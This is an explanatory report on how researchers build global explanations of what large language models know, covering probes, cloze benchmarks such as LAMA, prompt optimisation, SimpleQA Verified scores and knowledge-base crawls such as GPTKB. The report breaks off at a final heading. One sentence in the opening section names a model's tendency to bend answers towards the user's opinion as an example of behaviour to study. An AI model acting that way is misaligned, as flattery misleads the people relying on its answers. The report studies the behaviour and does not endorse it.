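# Global explanations of what prompted large language models know

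## What is a global explanation of a prompted language model?

A global explanation of a large language model describes what the model knows or does as a whole, whereas a local explanation accounts for one particular output. A list of the facts about France that a model states reliably would be a small part of a global explanation, and so would the finding that the model tends to agree with its user. Researchers develop global explanations either by asking the model questions and collecting its answers or by examining the numbers it computes while producing an answer. The two methods can lead to different conclusions about the same model.

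### How a language model produces an answer

A language model takes in text, called the prompt, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. A token is a word, a part of a word or a punctuation mark. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, use the prompt "New Orleans is in", for which a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. To write a longer text, the software picks a token with a fairly high probability, adds it to the end of the prompt and runs the model again. The pick is usually partly random, so the same question can get different answers on different runs, and careful studies ask each question several times.

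The model turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers that each change them a little. Each layer first adds information from earlier tokens to a token's vector, then applies a further computation to that vector alone. The model computes the probabilities for the next token from the final token's vector after the last layer, so that vector must contain all the information used in the prediction. These vectors are the model's internal states, also known as activations or hidden states, and the model computes them anew for each prompt.

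The parameters are the numbers that stay the same from prompt to prompt and determine what each layer does to the vectors. Large models have billions of them. Training sets their values by having the model predict the next token of a passage, then adjusting the parameters slightly to make the true next token more probable. A later phase, fine-tuning, often uses people's ratings of answers to make the model better at conversation. Whatever the finished model can state about France without a search engine or another tool comes from its parameters and is usually called parametric knowledge. Nobody wrote those facts into the model as a table, so anyone who wants such a table has to reconstruct it.

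A prompted model is one that people steer by writing instructions, without retraining it for each task. *Explainability for Large Language Models*, an early survey by Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), separated models that developers retrain for one task from models that users prompt, and discussed local and global explanations for both.

### Two families of global explanation

Suppose a model answers "Paris" when someone asks for the capital of France. A local explanation might come from deleting each word of the question in turn and measuring how far the probability of "Paris" falls; presumably it would fall furthest without the word "France". This would help explain that answer, but it wouldn't show whether the model can name the capital of Chad. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) point out in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that a person using a model mostly wants to know whether to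 accept a particular answer, while a developer may want to understand the model as a whole.

Their survey names two families of methods for building a global explanation. One queries the model to find out what it has learned, and the other looks for that knowledge in the model's internal representations. In practice, they differ in the access they require. A black-box method needs only a model's inputs and outputs, so it works on commercial models whose makers keep the parameters private. A white-box method uses the internal states or the parameters, so the researcher needs the model itself.

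Mumuni and Mumuni call their first family "probing" and include two very different methods in it, asking a model plain questions and training classifiers on its internal states. Luo and Specia (2024), in *From Understanding to Utilization*, also discuss text queries and classifiers under one heading. In this report, "probe" always means the classifier, and "prompting" or "questioning" means asking a model questions.

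To build a probe, a researcher runs many true and false statements through the model, saves the vector at the last token of each, and trains a small classifier to tell true from false using only those vectors. If the classifier then does well on statements it wasn't trained on, the vectors carry some information about truth. It is harder to tell how much of the classifier's accuracy is due to the model. Mumuni and Mumuni describe work by Hewitt and Liang in which classifiers scored about as well on random baselines with no linguistic content as on real representations, which suggests that a probe can sometimes learn its task without drawing on much information from the model. The same survey also cites evidence that a model may answer a question wrongly in one phrasing and correctly in another, so a wrong answer is weak evidence of ignorance.

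### Facts, abilities and tendencies

A global explanation may describe a body of facts, usually as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (France, capital, Paris). *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) asks a model for everything it knows about a given subject in the form of triples, because each triple is a separate claim that someone can check.

Another language model, called a model judge, now generally checks the claims, because there are hundreds of thousands of them. The judge in Giordano and Razniewski's study reads passages from Wikipedia and the web and decides whether they support a triple, contradict it or leave it open. On a sample of 200 judgements, it agreed with human raters 80% of the time. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) gave its judges an easier task, comparing a short answer with the correct one, and two judges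 from different companies agreed in 98.2% of cases. However, this figure measures agreement between two models, which could both make the same mistake. An error rate of one in five may have little effect on a ranking of models if the errors fall evenly, but it makes the verdict on any single triple much less reliable.

Philosophers distinguish abilities, or knowing how to do something, from knowing that something is so. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) discusses only the second. A model might state every rule of chess and still play badly, and researchers would have to make it play to find out, because no collection of triples would show this. Models also have behavioural tendencies, such as bending an answer towards the user's opinion, which have no correct answers to check against. The evidence for a tendency is a pattern over many conversations. A researcher may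 describe that pattern, or the model may describe it itself, with uncertain accuracy.

### Four ways to test one fact

Even a claim about a simple fact, such as "the model knows that Paris is the capital of France," can mean several things, each with its own test.

The simplest way to find out whether a model knows a fact is to ask it. Much of the early research gave the model a sentence to complete, such as "The capital of France is ...", and counted the fact as known if the model supplied "Paris". Fierro and colleagues note that one successful phrasing was enough, so a model that answered nearly any question about France with "Paris" would pass.

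A prompt can also list possible answers, such as Paris, Lyon, Marseille and Nice. Random guessing is then right a quarter of the time, and the model only has to recognise the answer, which it may be able to do even when it cannot produce it.

A stricter tester demands the right answer however the question comes. Calderon and colleagues did so for 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They wrote four questions for each fact, two in the direct order (what is the capital of France?) and two in reverse (Paris is the capital of which country?), with a different wording for each of the pair. They sampled eight answers to every question. For a question *q*, let *c* be the number of correct answers and *i* the number of incorrect ones, leaving out those that the judge could not grade as either. The grade is

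$$g(q) = \frac{c}{c+i}$$

and the model knows the fact only if the grade exceeds one half on all four questions.

Among facts that GPT-5 could supply in their original context, it correctly answered 82.9% of the direct questions but 74% of the reverse ones when it had to produce the answer without reasoning first. When the models chose from a list of options, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models, and were easier for nine of them. Open and multiple-choice questions can therefore lead to different conclusions about whether the same model knows the same fact. GPT-5 has since had successors, but nothing in the result suggests that the pattern is specific to one model.

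Wording mattered less than older work suggested. In *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021) found that models with about 100 million parameters, tiny by present standards, gave consistent answers to paraphrases less than 70% of the time. Calderon and colleagues ran 104 statistical comparisons between their two styles of wording and found no significant effect. But they compared overall distributions of performance, so answers about some individual facts may still change with the wording.

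The fourth test does not require the model to answer. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) takes the correct answers to a question ("Paris", "The city of Paris") and a set of plausible wrong ones, scores every answer, and counts how often a correct answer scores higher than a wrong one. With two correct forms and three wrong cities, there are six pairs. If the correct answer wins in five of them, the model's knowledge of the fact is 5/6 by that scoring method. The score may be the probability that the model gives to the answer's tokens, which is an output, or it may come from a probe that reads the internal states while the model processes the question and answer together. *Inside-Out* uses the term "hidden knowledge" for cases where the probe ranks answers better than any score from the outputs does.

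The definition excludes any probe trained on the fact being tested, because otherwise the knowledge might be in the probe rather than the model. Even so, the test is more like choosing from a list than answering an open question, because the tester gives the model "Paris" and examines what happens inside it. A model could therefore score high and still never say "Paris" when asked.

### What philosophers would require

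None of this settles whether passing a test amounts to knowing. Fierro and colleagues took five definitions of knowledge from philosophy, worked out what a language model would need to do to satisfy each one, and asked philosophers and computer scientists how far they agreed with the definitions. About half of the 105 respondents were philosophers, and a little over a third were computer scientists. In the table, *p* is any statement, "agree" means a rating of 4 or 5 out of 5, and "disagree" means a rating of 1 or 2.

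| Definition | A model knows *p* if | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | *p* is true, and the model believes it, believes all that follows from it and believes nothing that contradicts it | 49% disagree | 52% agree |
| Justified true belief | *p* is true, the model believes it, and there is some rationale for it | 47% agree, 34% disagree | 57% agree |
| Knowledge as basic | *p* is in the model's store of knowledge | 84% disagree | 57% disagree |
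| Intellectual virtue | *p* is true, and the model believes it purely out of truthfulness | 62% agree | 57% agree |
| Correct prediction | the model probably has true beliefs about *p* and its relevant consequences | 60% disagree | 31% agree, 36% disagree |

Belief here means high confidence in a statement relative to its alternatives. Models give fairly high probabilities to almost any grammatical sentence, so a high probability for "Paris is the capital of France" is not enough. It also has to be higher than the probability for "Lyon is the capital of France". The ranking test measures something close to this kind of belief, which is rather far from true belief in the full sense of the first row.

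How far shows in a small demonstration with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from 2024. The model answered that platypuses are mammals and that they have fur. It also answered that mammals do not lay eggs and that platypuses do. Together the last two answers imply that a platypus is not a mammal, so under the first definition the model does not know that it is one. Yet when the authors asked for a step-by-step explanation, the model gave a sound one, and they concluded that it has justified true belief. It passes the prediction test as well, since "mammals do not lay eggs" is right about nearly every mammal. The verdict changed with the definition, and the model did not. (One may suspect that plenty of people would fail the first definition over the platypus too.)

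The four tests of Paris match these definitions only loosely. Asking the question in every wording partly tests consistency, but it doesn't test any of the further consequences. None of the tests checks for a justification, which both philosophers and computer scientists lean towards requiring. When asked in 2024 whether language models currently know anything, 54% of the philosophers said no and 11% said yes, while 34% of the computer scientists said yes and 31% said no.

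### Why some authors write "belief"

Some researchers avoid the word "knowledge". Hase and colleagues prefer to speak of the beliefs *of* a model rather than the knowledge *in* it. They argue that a model may contain a great deal that counts as knowledge to its readers, but that it is hard to show that the model itself has justified true belief. The term "belief" also suits global explanation because beliefs can be false, and a full description of a model has to include what it gets wrong, such as the capitals of some countries.

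"Belief" needs its own standard, however, and researchers disagree about where to look for one. They usually infer a person's beliefs from choices, such as which bets the person accepts, but a model cannot collect winnings and may not care about money. Herrmann and Levinstein look instead at the model's internal states, which can be inspected. They would count a representation as belief-like to the degree that it is accurate, coherent, uniform across topics, and used in producing the model's output. *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) applied these criteria with probes. In large models, it found strong sensitivity to truth but only moderate coherence, and pushing the internal states along a probe's direction reliably changed what the models did.

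In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) predicted models' responses without examining their internals. They gave models cases with an unknown yes-or-no answer, such as whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, and made 16 different requests about each, asking them to state a probability, make a decision, or take or refuse a bet at given odds. From some of the responses they inferred a single number between 0 and 1, the model's supposed degree of belief, and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put outcomes in the right order roughly 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Weaker models were much less predictable. These results make behaviour look like better evidence than Herrmann and Levinstein allowed in 2024, even though the bets used imaginary money. But they concern judgements about a case described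 in the prompt, and a model could be consistent in those while being inconsistent about the facts in its parameters.

Friedman and Duede (2026) go further in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, where they argue that methods for reading beliefs off internal states are too fragile to be relied on as much as researchers do. If Friedman and Duede are right, a probe that finds "Paris" in a model that fails to say it shows little, but if Herrmann and Levinstein are right, the probe's result may be more informative than the model's failure to say it. This leaves open which description of the model to trust when the tests disagree.

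## What can a fixed set of questions show about a model's knowledge?

Most descriptions of a model's factual knowledge are based on a fixed list of questions with known answers. The researcher asks the model every question, grades the replies and reports the percentage that are correct. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) set the pattern for this work by asking whether a language model could serve as a database of facts.

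### How LAMA turns triples into blanks

The LAMA (Language Model Analysis) test takes most of its facts from Wikidata, a volunteer-maintained public knowledge base. For each relation, the researchers wrote one sentence with gaps for the subject and the object. To test the fact (Dante, place of birth, Florence), the model has to fill the blank in "Dante was born in ___". The largest part of LAMA has 34,039 facts about 41 relations. Smaller parts cover birth and death details, common sense ("Ravens can ___") and some general-knowledge questions.

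BERT, a Google model from 2018, performed best. It had learned to guess hidden words anywhere in a sentence, so the test closely resembled its training. For each blank, it ranked the roughly 21,000 words in the vocabulary shared by all the models in the study, and a fact counted as known only if the right word ranked first. Answers had to be a single token, which excluded names like New York.

The larger version of BERT, with 340 million parameters, got 32.3% of the Wikidata facts right, and the smaller one 31.1%. Accuracy varied widely between relations. The larger version scored 74.5% on capital cities but only 24.3% on relations where a subject can have several objects, such as shared borders. In a separate set of facts, it got 16.1% of birthplaces and 1.4% of birth dates right. Many of its mistakes were near misses. For example, it gave Rome as the birthplace of Francesco Bartolomeo Conti,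 with the correct answer, Florence, a close second.

These scores look less impressive given that always giving the most common answer for each relation scores 22%, because a few answers dominate some relations (more than half of the native languages are French). Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, therefore also computed a score that weights every distinct answer equally. On that score, always giving the most common answer gets 2.2%, while the smaller BERT still gets 22.8%, so BERT was doing a good deal more than giving the most common answer.

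### Why the score is called a lower bound

Petroni and colleagues found that other wordings worked better for some relations and worse for others, and they argued that LAMA therefore measures a lower bound on what a model knows. A model that learned from the sentence "The birth place of Barack Obama is Honolulu" might fail to complete "Barack Obama was born in ___", so a wrong answer doesn't show that the model doesn't know the fact. The argument also assumes that a model knows the facts it gets right.

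The second half of the argument is weaker, since a model can also be right by luck or by association. The LAMA paper warned that BERT might only have learned which words tend to occur together. The bound holds only if lucky answers are rare or the researcher subtracts them.

Most follow-up work addressed the first half by looking for better wordings. Jiang and colleagues collected candidates by taking phrases from Wikipedia sentences that mention both the subject and the object of a known triple, and by translating existing prompts into German and back to get paraphrases. They then tested the candidates on a separate set of triples and kept the best. One well-chosen prompt per relation raised the smaller BERT from 31.1% to 34.1%, and a weighted combination of several prompts raised it to 39.6%. Small edits sometimes had large effects. For example, changing "plays in" to "plays at" in the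 sentence about a player's position added 23 points for that relation.

The score reached 52.6% when a fact counted as known if any candidate prompt drew the correct answer, although trying dozens of prompts also makes a lucky guess more likely. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) likewise found that models hold more facts than the best single sentence pattern can retrieve.

*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) uses a program to write the prompt. The program starts with a few placeholder tokens after the subject and repeatedly swaps one for whichever token most increases the probability of the right answers, using up to 1,000 training facts per relation. This search requires access to the model's parameters, though anyone can use the finished prompt. The resulting prompts raised BERT's score to 43.3%, but hardly anyone would write them. For a player's position,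 for example, the program put "ediatric striker ice baseman defensive" between the subject and the blank. Shin and colleagues concluded that BERT contained more factual knowledge than earlier estimates suggested.

Wording still affects newer models' answers, at least in multiple-choice tests. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026), rewording only the wrong options lowered the scores of models with one to eight billion parameters by 12 to 13% on a set of easy science questions. Frontier models were also sensitive to phrasing.

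### When the prompt supplies the answer

A program that tunes a prompt on a thousand facts may put some of what it learns from them into the prompt. Shin and colleagues guarded against a crude form of this by barring proper nouns and correct answers from their prompts, but Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, showed that this was not enough. AutoPrompt's wording for "position held" was "explorers voting municipal → consecrated", which made BERT answer "bishop" for every person in the test.

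The first step was to check whether the training facts could help predict the test answers. A simple word-counting classifier, trained on those facts without a language model, answered 24.6% of LAMA correctly. It had learned that anything with "football" in its name probably belongs to FIFA, and that Chevrolet makes the Chevrolet Impala.

To test whether prompts exploit such patterns, Zhong and colleagues tuned prompts for a copy of BERT whose parameters were all random, so it contained no factual knowledge. AutoPrompt failed completely on this copy, but their own method, OptiPrompt, which tunes vectors directly instead of choosing words, still produced some correct answers. When they randomised only the vectors that represent the input words, both methods produced some correct answers.

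Finally, they divided LAMA into an easy group and a hard group. A fact was easy if the word-counting classifier, or a randomised BERT trained on the same facts, could predict it, and hard otherwise. The table shows the percentage correct for the smaller BERT.

| Prompt | Hard (23,493) | Easy (10,546) | All facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten, from LAMA | 24.3 | 41.5 | 31.1 |
| Best single prompt of Jiang and colleagues | 25.6 | 47.0 | 34.1 |
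| AutoPrompt | 26.7 | 68.2 | 42.2 |
| OptiPrompt | 33.0 | 75.6 | 48.6 |

AutoPrompt's 11-point improvement over handwritten prompts comes almost entirely from the easy group, where it gains 27 points, compared with 2.4 in the hard group. OptiPrompt gains nearly nine points on the hard facts, which is decent evidence that handwritten prompts miss things BERT knows, though not conclusive, because the training facts may contain patterns that none of the controls caught. BERT may also know facts in the easy group, such as that BMW makes the BMW E9, but the test can't show whether it does. The original claim therefore holds only in part. A handwritten prompt underestimates knowledge, but a score from an optimised prompt is no longer a safe lower bound.

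### Examples in place of instructions

Prompts can avoid the search for wordings by giving examples of a relation instead of describing it. *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) reported that a few demonstrations in the prompt drastically improve a model's predictions. In *Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs*, Wu, Khan and colleagues (2024) used only demonstrations. To ask for Einstein's year of birth, they write "Feynman 1918 Heisenberg 1901 Einstein" and let the model continue. The prompt never states the relation, so there is no description to tune. They point out that one of the successful prompts of Jiang and colleagues, "x is elected y", implicitly rules out unelected posts such as professor.

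The model has to work out the question from many examples, and Wu and colleagues settled on 50. Including made-up people among the examples did little harm, but giving real people the wrong birth years badly disturbed nearby predictions. On 12 relations and four open models, the method got 61% of facts right on average, against 45% for handwritten prompts. When the models chose among 100 possible answers, so that the form of the reply no longer mattered, the figures were 78% and 71%. More than half of the original advantage therefore seems to have come from showing the model what an answer should look like.

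Fifty examples could also reveal which answers are common, a problem similar to the one Zhong and colleagues found. Wu and colleagues limited this risk by using only relations with at least 100 different answers. They also caution that a model that continues "France Paris; Spain Madrid; Germany" with "Berlin" has matched a pattern between pairs but might not connect that pattern with the word "capital".

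### Popular and rare facts

LAMA's facts are a convenience sample, and a model's average score on such a sample depends heavily on how famous the subjects are. *Head-to-Tail* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measures this effect with 18,171 questions about films, books, academic research and general topics. It ranks entities by popularity, for instance by the number of votes on the film site IMDb, and divides the list into three parts that each account for a third of the total popularity. For films, the most popular part (the head) contains 767 titles, while the least popular (the tail) contains more than 7.5 million.

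GPT-4, the best of the 16 models in the study, correctly answered 40.3% of questions about the head, 33.4% about the middle and 19.0% about the tail. Its accuracy dropped more steeply on questions about films and film people, from 59.3% for the head to 10.9% for the tail.

GPT-4 scored 31% overall, but this figure depends on the authors' choice to ask the same number of questions about each part. In the film section, GPT-4 averaged 42%. Over 98% of the entries there belong to the tail, so the average would fall below 12% if every entry counted equally. The 42% is closer to GPT-4's accuracy on questions people are likely to ask, while the lower figure is closer to the share of the database it could reproduce.

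Sun and colleagues also let models answer "unsure", and the models differed widely in how often they gave an answer. GPT-4 answered 31% of the questions correctly and 20% incorrectly, and did not answer the rest. An early LLaMA model with 33 billion parameters answered 18% correctly and 80% incorrectly. Adding an example question of the same type to the prompt raised ChatGPT's accuracy on popular subjects from 29% to 38%, but also raised its rate of wrong answers from 17% to 25%. Sun and colleagues suspect that the example made ChatGPT more likely to answer, in which case part of the apparent gain in knowledge came from more guessing.

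### Scores on a current benchmark

All these models and their scores are now obsolete. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) made a more recent test of the same kind, *SimpleQA Verified*, by reducing an OpenAI set of 4,326 questions to 1,000. The original set included 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. A typical remaining question asks for the exact birth date of the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim.

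Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 54.5% of the questions correctly and Gemini 3 Pro 72.1%, according to Google DeepMind (2025). Newer models have since replaced both. Haas and colleagues deliberately made the set hard by favouring questions that three leading models of the time had all got wrong and dropping some that all three got right. A model that scores 72% on it could therefore know a much larger share of the facts that people usually ask about.

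The benchmark's official score combines two numbers, the share *a* of all questions that the model gets right and the share *b* that it gets right among those it attempts:

$$F = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

A model that attempts 40 out of 100 questions and gets 36 right scores 0.51. A model that attempts all 100 and gets 51 right receives the same score, although it has shown knowledge of 15 more facts.

Models differ widely in how often they decline to answer. The research group Epoch AI reports on its *SimpleQA Verified* page that, when given only the bare question, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 64% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%. In August 2026 Epoch AI added an instruction not to decline and withdrew its older scores. It also suspects that the training data of Qwen3-Max-Instruct included the questions. Such contamination is a risk with any fixed, public set of questions.

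### Availability bias

A fixed set of questions can reveal only the knowledge its designers thought to ask about, however well the questions are worded and the answers graded. *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) calls this limit availability bias, a term the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman used for people's habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Hu and colleagues report that GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, has substantial knowledge about hobbies and periods of art that existing knowledge bases don't cover, so no sample of triples from those knowledge bases, however large, would have uncovered it.

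A fixed list of questions can also miss mistakes. It can catch a model giving the wrong birthplace for Dante, but not a false belief about a person who doesn't exist, because nobody would put that person on the list. The alternative is a crawl, which uses the model's own answers to generate the next questions. A crawl of GPT-4.1 produced 100 million triples, whereas LAMA, a fixed question set, covers about 50,000 facts, according to *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025).

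### What a score of 75% would mean

Suppose that a researcher draws 1,000 triples at random from Wikidata, turns each into a question, and finds that a model answers 750 correctly. The usual formula for sampling error gives a 95% interval of

$$0.75 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{1000}} \approx 0.75 \pm 0.027$$

The researcher can conclude that the model would answer roughly 72 to 78% of Wikidata's triples correctly, given the same wording, instructions and grading. That is a strong result from so few questions, since Wikidata contains over 1.6 billion statements. But it is specific to Wikidata, where scholarly articles make up 38% of the entries, as Ghosh and colleagues note. A sample with the same number of triples from each relation could give quite a different percentage.

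It would be too generous to say that the model knows 75% of those triples. Suppose that it knows a share *k*, guesses whenever it doesn't know, and guesses right with probability *g*. Its expected score is then *k* + (1 − *k*)*g*. With *g* at 22%, the success rate of the commonest answer in LAMA, a score of 75% corresponds to

$$k = \frac{0.75 - 0.22}{1 - 0.22} \approx 0.68$$

The correction is rough, because *g* differs between relations and a model may guess better than that. The 250 failures also don't necessarily show missing knowledge. Some may come from a poorly worded question, a refusal or an error in Wikidata, and in others the model may have stored the fact but be unable to retrieve it.

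The score is even less informative about single topics. If 20 of the 1,000 triples concern chemistry and the model gets 15 of them right, the 95% interval for chemistry runs from about 53 to 89%. The test measures how much of Wikidata the model can reproduce, so a score of 75% does not mean that 75% of what the model says is true. When the model chooses which facts to state, it can include facts about subjects that Wikidata lacks.

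A fixed list is most useful for comparing models, because every model gets the same questions. But models with equal scores may still know different facts. Two models that each answer 750 of the 1,000 questions correctly may have only 500 correct answers in common. Wu and colleagues found such differences within families of models that generally share their training data. The largest Llama 2 model got only about 80% of the facts that the smallest one had got right.

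## How is a model's knowledge crawled into a knowledge base?

A crawl begins with a single name. A program asks the model for facts about it, picks out the other names in the answer, and then asks about each of those, much as a search engine explores the web by following the links on every page it fetches. The program stores the facts as triples, and at some stage has to work out which names refer to the same thing.

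### LMCRAWL

*Crawling The Internal Knowledge-Base of Language Models* (Cohen, Geva and colleagues, 2023) presents LMCRAWL, the earliest crawler of this kind, built for a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. Starting from Alan Turing, for example, LMCRAWL first prompts the model for other names for him. It then prompts for relations that apply to him, giving seven examples from Wikidata, and gets answers such as "educated at" and "place of birth". Next it prompts for other wordings of each relation, and finally for the objects, one relation at a time. It adds "King's College" to the knowledge base as a place where Turing studied only if at least two wordings of the relation produce that answer.

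GPT-3 tended to give an answer even when it didn't know one, so the researchers used examples in the prompt to teach it to decline. Five of the ten examples were questions that it had got wrong, such as where the footballer Ferydoon Zandi was born, paired with the answer "Don't know".

On the 20 subjects used to develop the method, a plain version produced 12.5 facts per subject, 77.5% of them correct. Adding "Don't know" as a possible answer raised accuracy to 82.9% but reduced the yield to 10.2 facts. LMCRAWL, which also uses the alternative wordings, produced 13.0 facts per subject, 88.3% of them correct. Its accuracy on 100 other subjects was 83.3%, and this hardly fell when the crawl continued to the entities in the first answers.

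Cohen and colleagues stopped after two steps, with about 70 facts per subject, citing the cost of the requests and the risk that one early mistake would lead to many more. If a subject has two names and ten relations, and the program tries four wordings of each relation, it needs 2 × 10 × 4 = 80 requests for the objects alone. At that rate, the 5.8 million entities in the next crawl described here would have required over 460 million requests.

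### One request per entity

Hu and colleagues had criticised fixed question sets for availability bias. Their method, GPTKB, uses one request per entity. They dropped the separate questions about relations because these did not scale. They prompt the model to return all the facts it can about the subject as triples, including at least one that gives the subject's type, such as (Vannevar Bush, instanceOf, person).

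When the prompt didn't suggest how many facts to return, the models gave nearly as many triples for obscure subjects as for Einstein. The researchers therefore added that very popular subjects may have 50 to 100 facts or more, and less popular ones perhaps 5 or 10. This worked, but it also made some of the suggested numbers unusually common as triple counts. About 860,000 of the 2.9 million entities in the finished knowledge base have 10 triples, and another 66,000 have 50. The number of triples about a subject is therefore a poor measure of the model's knowledge of it.

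LMCRAWL also let the model decline to give a single fact, whereas GPTKB's prompt asks for an empty list if the model doesn't know the subject at all. If the model recognises a minor politician but knows only three facts about them, the prompt doesn't explicitly allow it to stop there, and the suggestion of 5 or 10 facts may encourage it to invent more.

The program then has to decide which objects to ask about next. In early attempts it followed every object and ended up collecting translations and facts about words. Hu and colleagues therefore restricted it to named entities, such as people, organisations and works of art. Existing software for recognising names is designed for whole sentences and struggled with isolated phrases, so they used the language model itself to identify the named entities.

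### Three steps from Vannevar Bush

The crawl started from Vannevar Bush, the American engineer whose 1945 essay "As We May Think" imagined a system of linked documents. The choice was a tribute to him and made little difference to the result, because general knowledge is so densely connected that a crawl from almost any well-known starting point reaches the same entities.

GPT-4o-mini returned about 40 triples for Bush. Bush's page in GPTKB lists the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) as an affiliation, Everett in Massachusetts as the birthplace, and Douglas Engelbart and Tim Berners-Lee as people Bush influenced. All of these are entities with their own pages. Bush's fields, such as computer science and engineering, are plain text, so the crawl did not continue from them. The division is sometimes inconsistent. The National Medal of Science is an entity, but another award on the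 page, the Presidential Medal of Freedom, is plain text.

The program adds new entities to the back of a queue and works from the front. This order, called breadth-first search, means that it asks about everything one step from Bush before anything two steps away. GPTKB's *Science: The Endless Frontier* page places Bush's report on science policy one step away and lists the United States Government Printing Office as its publisher, so the Printing Office could then join the queue for the second step. By other routes, the crawl reached MIT in one step, Alan Turing in two and Kyoto in three.

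The number of steps between two things doesn't reliably show how closely they are related. GPTKB's page for the *National Science Board's Vannevar Bush Award* lists the award as five steps from the man it honours, and says the crawl found it through Theodore Hesburgh, a priest and university president. The award's long name may be part of the reason, since the crawl could have found the same award earlier under a shorter name.

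### Merging relations

By the end of the crawl, GPT-4o-mini had used 788,000 different names for relations, including obvious duplicates such as "instanceOf", "isA" and "InstanceOf". Hu and colleagues then merged the duplicates using embeddings, which are vectors that represent the meaning of a piece of text. The similarity of two names is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction.

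The program goes through the relations from the most frequent to the least. For each relation *r*, it finds the most similar relation among the more frequent ones, and merges the two if their similarity exceeds a threshold *t*(*r*). Let *f*(*r*) be the number of triples that use *r*, and *f*<sub>max</sub> the number that use the most frequent relation. The threshold is

$$t(r) = \min\left(0.95,\ \max\left(0.75,\ 1.4 \times \frac{\log f(r)}{\log f_{\max}}\right)\right)$$

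The most frequent relation, "instance_of", occurs in 3.1 million triples. For a rare relation with 50 triples, the formula gives

$$1.4 \times \frac{\log 50}{\log 3{,}100{,}000} \approx 1.4 \times 0.26 \approx 0.37$$

which the lower limit raises to 0.75. For "art_style", a common relation with 84,000 triples, the same calculation gives 1.4 × 0.76 ≈ 1.06, which the upper limit reduces to 0.95. A rare relation can therefore disappear into one with a moderately similar name, while a common relation merges only with a near-duplicate. (The count of 3.1 million dates from after the merging, so these figures are approximate.)

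The sliding scale affects few relations, because the threshold rises above 0.75 only for those with more than about 3,000 triples. The knowledge base has 101 million triples, so at most 34,000 relations can be that common, and at least 95% of the 788,000 relation names had the same threshold of 0.75. Merging left 567,000 names.

This method can create false statements because two relation names may look alike but have opposite meanings. The relation "founder" leads from a company to a person, and "founder of" leads the other way. Ghosh and colleagues found that the merging step had combined the two in a later version, GPTKB v1.5. Such a merge turns the correct triple (Bill Gates, founder of, Microsoft) into (Bill Gates, founder, Microsoft), which means that Microsoft founded Bill Gates.

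A merging error may also have affected GPTKB's page on Vannevar Bush, who built an early mechanical computer called the differential analyzer. In version 1.5, the page contains the triple (Vannevar Bush, developedBy, differential analyzer), which means that the machine developed Bush. Merging "developed" into "developedBy" would explain the reversal, though GPT-4.1 may have made the mistake itself. Ghosh and colleagues also found a television series whose "method" was its identification number in the film database IMDb, and they suspected a merging error there too.

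Merges can also form chains. When a relation matches a more frequent one that the program has already merged, it joins the whole group, including names it doesn't resemble. A false triple in the finished knowledge base therefore doesn't by itself show that the model holds a false belief. Someone would have to check the model's original answer.

### Classes and duplicates

The same procedure reduced 103,000 class names (names for types of thing) to 4,715. To arrange these classes in a hierarchy, the program prompted the model for broad categories and had it rate each class from 1 (most general) to 10 (most specific). Starting with the most general classes, the program then placed each one under the most specific category that the model accepted as its parent. The top of the hierarchy therefore comes from a direct prompt about how to organise knowledge, not from the crawl. A model used as a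 judge rated 64% of the links in the hierarchy as correct.

Hu and colleagues removed duplicate entities only among people. They merged two entries with the same birth date if their name similarity exceeded 0.85 and 30% of their triples were identical. This can merge John F. Kennedy with John Fitzgerald Kennedy, but presumably not if the model gave one of them the wrong birth date. Duplicates of other kinds of entity remained. The river Elbe, for instance, appears under at least five names, including "Elbe River", "River Elbe" and "river Elbe".

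### From GPT-4o-mini to GPT-4.1

The program sent GPT-4o-mini up to a million entities at a time, in 100 parallel batches of 10,000. It submitted 5.8 million entities in total and got a non-empty answer for 2.9 million. The other half were either subjects the model had no knowledge of or phrases it no longer classified as named entities, and the totals don't separate the two. The crawl took 27 hours and cost $3,500, including trial runs.

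The researchers stopped the crawl ten steps from Bush, before it ran out of names, so the 101 million triples are what GPT-4o-mini had produced by then and not a measure of everything it knew.

They estimated that a crawl of GPT-4o, a much larger model, would cost about $825,000, assuming that a model's knowledge grows roughly in proportion to its parameters. In *GPTKB v1.5*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) then crawled GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models of mid-2025, for $14,136. They used the same method and again stopped at ten steps. The crawl took 18 days and found 6.1 million entities, more than twice as many as before. It produced about the same number of triples, however, because GPT-4.1 gave only 16 per entity on average, compared with 35 for GPT-4o-mini.

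Merging also reduced the number of relation names by 59%, from 936,000 to 381,000, compared with 28% in the first crawl, so there were more opportunities for false merges. Version 1.5 records the step at which the crawl found each entity and the entity that led to it, so a reader can trace any page back to Vannevar Bush.

### Telling entities apart during the crawl

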